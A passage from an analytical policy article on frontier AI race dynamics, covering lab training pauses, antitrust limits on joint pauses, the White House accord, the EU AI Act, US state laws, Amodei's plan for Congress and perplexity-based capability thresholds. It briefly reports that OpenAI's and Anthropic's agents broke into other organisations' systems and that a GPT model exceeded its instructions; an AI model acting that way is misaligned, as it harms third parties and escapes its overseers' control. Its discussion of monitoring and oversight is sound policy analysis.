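OpenAI's financing is harder to interpret. The Financial Times reported that the company was struggling to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after planning to raise $30 billion at $1.4 trillion. Its pauses may have discouraged investors, but it had also made an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in one quarter, and one investor blamed competition from Anthropic's share sale.

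### Did anyone slow down in response?

In Gan's model, when one laboratory almost stops its research, its rivals also slow down, but only partly. No AI company publishes monthly figures on how much of its compute goes to capability research, so outsiders have to rely on announcements and release dates.

These events favour Gan's prediction only weakly. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training in August, but each had just discovered that its own agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Those discoveries explain both pauses even if neither company was reacting to the other. Anthropic's delay in November came two months after OpenAI's larger pause and could be a partial response to it, although Amodei gives different reasons for the delay. Google's quick releases suggest that it did not slow down in response, but a company finishes pretraining a model well before launching it, so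 Google's November releases would probably have looked the same even if it had slowed its research in October.

The pauses so far have also been much smaller than the one in the model, where a laboratory cuts its research to almost nothing for years. With Gan's numbers, a small slowdown by one laboratory does not change the others' pace, so the lack of a clear response is roughly what he would predict and is not evidence that rivals would ignore a long pause.

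Anthropic didn't make its delay depend on what anyone else does. This kept the decision simple but gave Google and OpenAI no reward for delaying too. According to a report that Fudan University summarises, a lone pause would achieve much less than a joint one. The report therefore proposes that laboratories in several countries stop together, under the same conditions, and check on one another.

### Marketing, or a pause they needed anyway

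In August Siegler listed cynical explanations for the companies' calls for pacing. They might want to keep new competitors out, or to slow their spending before selling shares, or they might have run out of compute. He also thought they might be frightened by what they saw in their own models. In September David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the calls for pacing were "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape the rules in their own favour.

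The timing of Anthropic's share sale only partly fits the marketing theory. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers took Amodei's September essay as a ploy ahead of the sale. But the November delay came eleven days after the sale, when Anthropic already had investors' money. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Other news may have moved the price, but investors did not treat a six-week delay as a disaster. If they were rewarding Anthropic for caution, then this kind of caution costs a company little, and rivals have less excuse for avoiding it.

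The suggestion that Anthropic needed the pause anyway is more convincing. Any company would want to fix 18,000 security flaws and stop thieves from copying its most valuable property. Anthropic was also short of compute in the third quarter, and postponing a large training run leaves more chips for customers, though no published document gives that as a motive. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 also has a commercial explanation, because businesses do not want a model that exceeds its instructions. Restraint that serves both the company and the public is still useful, but it is not evidence of what the company would do if safety and profit conflicted.

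Amodei answers that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, and that this changes how other companies behave. For example, when recruits tell him they joined because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top", but admits that although Anthropic has more influence when it leads, leading also speeds up the whole field.

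thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting story but doubts the wider strategy. Recruits may name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about, and the standard at the "top" may still be far too low. The promise about outside evaluators gives some support to that doubt. It was the measure that OpenAI copied fastest, yet according to thezvi neither company has given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

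## Rules that would bind all the competitors

A company loses few customers by being slow if all its rivals have to be slow too. In the example of the three-month delay, a company lost 13 times as much by waiting alone as by waiting along with everyone else. Companies could try to agree to this among themselves, or governments could require it by law. Either way, someone has to be able to detect a breach and impose a penalty larger than the company's gain from it.

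### Agreements between companies

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains how courts apply it. They usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output without asking whether the companies had a good reason. They judge most other agreements by a "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against their harm.

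An agreement among competitors to pause development restricts output, so courts might automatically find it illegal. They have reason to be suspicious even if the companies' motive is safety, because a cartel would do the same for profit. Finished models are very profitable, and companies spend heavily on new ones largely to keep their customers. If every company stopped at once, they could all save that money and keep charging for their existing models.

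Felstead applies the law to four forms of joint pausing that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. In each, a company stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, and its rivals stop work on similar models.

| Form | What holds the companies to it | Antitrust risk in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
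| Pausing agreement | A contract between the companies | Considerable |
| Shared auditor | Each company's separate contract with the same auditor | Uncertain, though independent tests might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation | None for companies that comply |

Courts generally refuse to enforce illegal agreements, so if a judge found the agreement to pause unlawful, a company that broke it would owe the others nothing.

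The same law could prevent OpenAI from keeping its old promise to stop competing with a careful rival and start helping it. Felstead notes that OpenAI could lawfully decide on its own to stop competing. But it would have to arrange the help with the rival, and a court might see that arrangement as an agreement to restrict output.

Companies can cooperate in many ways without stopping development. Felstead thinks they could probably test each other's models, report accidents to each other and jointly build models for safety research. They would take a greater legal risk if they also exchanged release dates or pricing plans. If two laboratories agreed on a minimum price for their safest models, a court could rule the agreement illegal even if they spent all the extra money on safety.

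Uncertainty about antitrust law can deter even lawful cooperation. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors. A company can ask the Justice Department for its view of a particular plan, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can still sue.

European law addresses the problem more directly. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that limit "technical development", and the European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The Commission did not object to the carmakers' joint work on quality standards for the cleaning fluid. By analogy, AI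 companies could probably agree on a common test for dangerous abilities, but not on a limit on how safe their products should be.

The EU allows a restrictive agreement if it brings benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. A short pause after a failed test might meet these conditions. An open-ended pause would have trouble meeting the last two.

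In the United States, an antitrust exemption could build on the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993. The act requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research, and it lets companies that notify the government limit damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount. But it excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product. Felstead proposes an exception for safety pauses with a narrow trigger, a time limit and a transparent, reviewable process. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a different exemption, based on a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. This exemption would cover information and assistance related to the risks of frontier models, but apparently not a pause.

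*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to work on safety. That is probably right for shared testing but doubtful for a joint limit on speed. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, opposed an exemption because a few companies from one country would write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". If a legislature set the limit instead, the companies would need no waiver and would not write the rules.

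### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team make sure the monitoring works, use an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards, and these meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

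The accord sets no penalties. Its signatories wrote that they are "committed to doing this" and that it might make sense to put the steps into law over time. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026). The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, so it might pursue a company that falsely claimed to comply. But a company could openly withdraw without legal consequences. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei welcomed the accord but warned that one company breaking its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public.

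The accord also sets no limit on how fast a company develops. Gan concludes that in his model the accord does not change the race, because each laboratory is still more likely to win the prize if it arrives earlier. Audits could lead companies to do more safety work, so he raises every laboratory's safety research from 5% to 25% of its compute. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, but the laboratories respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%. With the same amount of safety research and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4%.

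This calculation probably exaggerates how much the companies would speed up, because at those shares safety and capability research use all of the compute and leave none for customers. Gan leaves revenue from customers out of his laboratories' goals, but a real company needs that revenue. Audits could also slow a company down if its board refused to release a model before the auditor had finished. The company would then have a reason to hurry the auditor, as companies have hurried their own testers.

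The accord also does little to help companies notice when a rival speeds up, because it doesn't require them to publish the audit results.

### What existing laws can stop

None of the main laws on frontier models in Europe and the United States limits the speed of development. The EU's AI Act comes closest, because it lets officials keep a model off the market.

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Felstead says these duties have raised safety practices in a coordinated way. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer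 to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The Commission's power over sales matters more than the fine. In the delay example, a company with planned revenue of $7.5 billion would lose $1.95 billion if it tested for three months longer than its rivals. The maximum fine would be $225 million, so a company that cared only about money would skip the tests and pay the fine. If Europe provided a third of its sales, losing that market for the model's six best months would cost another $2 billion, and skipping the tests would no longer be profitable. But if the Commission took three months to act, that loss would fall to $1 billion, and skipping the tests would again be more profitable.

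The Act has less effect on what happens inside a company, because it largely exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. A company that used a new model only to help design the next one could argue that most of its duties had not begun.

The Act exempts open-weight models from some of its paperwork, unless they pose systemic risk. Enforcement is a greater difficulty, because an order to withdraw a model does not remove the copies people have already downloaded. Testing these models before release is therefore especially valuable. Developers in countries without such rules can still publish what they like. Open-weight models are an estimated four months behind the best closed ones, so rules that bind only some countries might delay the spread of a dangerous ability by months but not prevent it. Software companies could use that time to fix the flaws that a model with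 that ability would find.

American states have mostly required disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation.

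New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). It requires similar disclosures, gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, and carries penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature first passed a version that prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped that prohibition. Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits. All three laws let the company decide whether to release a model.

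SB 53 also makes a large developer liable for breaking its own published framework. This gives voluntary promises some legal force, but the company can rewrite the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. A $1 million penalty is negligible compared with the cost of a delay, so the law depends mainly on whistleblowers, customers and courts using what companies disclose. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with SB 53 while keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy. He worries that companies will write one document for the law and follow another.

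### Amodei's plan for Congress

Amodei wants a federal law that reaches further. In June 2026 he asked for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic proposed fines based on a company's worldwide revenue, which would increase with repeated violations.

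His outline of 30 November has five parts:

- A developer would assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before selling it.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the model. The government could block its release, internal use or training.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with an employee's access.
- A company would wait 60–90 days before using a more capable new model to improve future models.
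- The government could stop a model's training or use if its capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

An agency's power to block a model would change a company's incentives most. Skipping three months of tests gains a company nothing if it can't sell the model without passing them. It would instead press the testers to make the tests quick or easy. The agency could assign testers to companies so that the testers don't compete for business by being lenient, as New York's garages seem to have done.

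thezvi supports required tests and risk reports but doubts that they would have teeth. The major laboratories already test their models, and he thinks xAI or Meta could easily game a risk report if they wanted to. A power to block answers part of this objection, but only if officials are willing to use it against a company that says its report is complete.

The waiting period would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. Amodei said that models cannot yet build their successors without people but could be "capable of it in the near future", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. By the same calculation as for Anthropic's own 14-day rule, a company that waited 60–90 days would lose 10–15 days of progress if the new model made research 20% faster, and 30–45 days if it doubled the speed. However fast research became, a company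 could use a new model to help build its successor at most about six times a year with a 60-day wait, or four times with a 90-day wait, so a compounding lead would be worth less.

Congress would have to define carefully what counts as a new model, because a company could otherwise avoid the wait by releasing its improvements as a series of small updates. Evaluators inside the company would also need to see its computing records to tell which model was doing the research.

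### Would the rules protect the largest companies?

David Sacks described the companies' appeals for pacing as a bid for regulatory capture. The charge is more serious against a law than against a voluntary pause, because a law also binds smaller competitors. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) makes the related argument that outside evaluators would come from a safety movement with close financial and personal ties to Anthropic.

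The cost of testing weighs more heavily on small companies than on large ones. If a required testing programme cost $50 million a year, it would take 0.07% of Anthropic's annualised revenue of $68 billion but 10% of the revenue of a company earning $500 million. California limits this problem by applying its strictest duties only to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. A federal law could do the same, although a small company with a very dangerous model would then escape the strictest rules.

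Some of Amodei's requests do not fit the theory that Anthropic only wants protection. As thezvi quotes him, he wants states to remain free to pass stricter safety laws in most areas, and he does not want compliance with a new law to protect companies from lawsuits. The waiting period would also bind the leaders first, giving followers time to catch up.

But there is also evidence that a company's draft bill can serve the company. In October, safety advocates complained that a leaked bill by Anthropic would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The danger of capture is a good reason for Congress to set the thresholds and choose testers with no financial ties to any developer, but a weaker reason for letting each company judge its own models.

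### Chinese developers

Trump argues that slowing down would help China. He answered the September calls for restraint with "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* (2026) reports.

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the estimated gap of four months roughly indicates the American lead. Suppose each American company completes two frontier models a year and loses 30–45 days of progress on each to the waiting period. The loss would total 60–90 days a year, and Chinese developers who did not slow down could close the gap in 16 months to two years. If new models speed up research by only 20%, closing the gap would take four to six years.

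This overstates the danger if Chinese developers depend on American progress, because those who train on the answers of American models would have less to copy if those models improved more slowly. Amodei also wants to hold China back by blocking shipments of chips and chip-making equipment, cutting off its remote access to data centres, and acting against such copying. According to thezvi, he supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills for this purpose.

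In his September essay, Amodei wrote that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little strategic advantage. The calculation supports this claim as long as AI contributes only modestly to research. If AI comes to contribute much more, the claim depends on the export controls working or China slowing down too.

Huamani and Chan describe the levels of international agreement that Amodei considers possible. The easiest would be a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, followed in order of difficulty by required tests before release, a limit on recursive self-improvement, and a full pause. Open Magazine reports that China promotes cooperation but rejects the idea that AI governance is a contest China must be stopped from winning. In his second essay, Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian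 states might build powerful AI first.

### OpenAI's limits and how to measure them

Altman and Brockman put more weight on how capable a model is than on how quickly a company improves it. In their statement for OpenAI, they propose limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. These limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. To pass each threshold, a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor the model.

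They suggest perplexity as the most promising basis for the thresholds, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next pieces of a passage the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A model that gives every correct piece a probability of one in eight therefore has a perplexity of 8. Lower is better.

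Companies cannot compare their models' perplexities directly, because the models divide text into different pieces, called tokens. Suppose Company A's model divides a passage of 400 characters into 100 tokens and has a perplexity of 8, while Company B's divides it into 80 tokens and has a perplexity of 12. B's model predicts the passage better despite its higher perplexity, because it needs 80 × log₂ 12, or about 287, bits of information to reproduce the passage, while A's needs 100 × log₂ 8, or 300. An inspector can allow for the difference in tokens by comparing bits per character, which are 0.75 for A and about 0.72 for B.

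Other problems are harder to correct. A model that saw the passage during training will score too well, so the inspector needs text that no company has seen. Training a model to follow instructions can make it more useful but worse at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity also leaves out the tools a model can use and how long it may work on a problem, both of which affect how dangerous it is.

Compute is easier to count, but a fixed limit on it soon becomes too loose. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained at the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations with an eighth as many two years later. Compute is still a good enough measure for choosing which models need a closer look, but it is too rough to be the only basis for ordering a company to stop.

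### Standards bodies and the position in Congress

Demis Hassabis favours a standards body for AI. In earlier interviews he cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, as one model for it. That agency can report a violation, but governments have to impose any penalty. An AI standards body would likewise need a law requiring companies to get its approval before releasing a system. Without such a law, a company could ignore a bad result and release the system anyway.

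| Proposal | Who would check | What a breach would cost | Incentive it would change | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's five principles | Government agencies, licensed testers and evaluators inside companies | The government could block training, use or release; Anthropic's June plan adds fines | Skipping tests would gain nothing, and a compounding lead would be worth less | An outline for Congress, not a bill |
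| Altman and Brockman's capability limits | Not specified | Not specified | A careful company would no longer fall behind at each threshold | A statement of principles, not a bill |
| Hassabis's standards body | The body's own experts | Depends on the powers governments give it | Companies could no longer set their own pass marks, if approval were compulsory | A proposal, not a bill |

Amodei complained in June that legislation moves very slowly while AI advances "at a lightning pace". The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic.

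Some members of Congress want stricter rules. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. A ban would remove the reward for building it first, but officials would still have to decide which models count as superintelligent, and Chinese developers could continue unless their own government also banned it.
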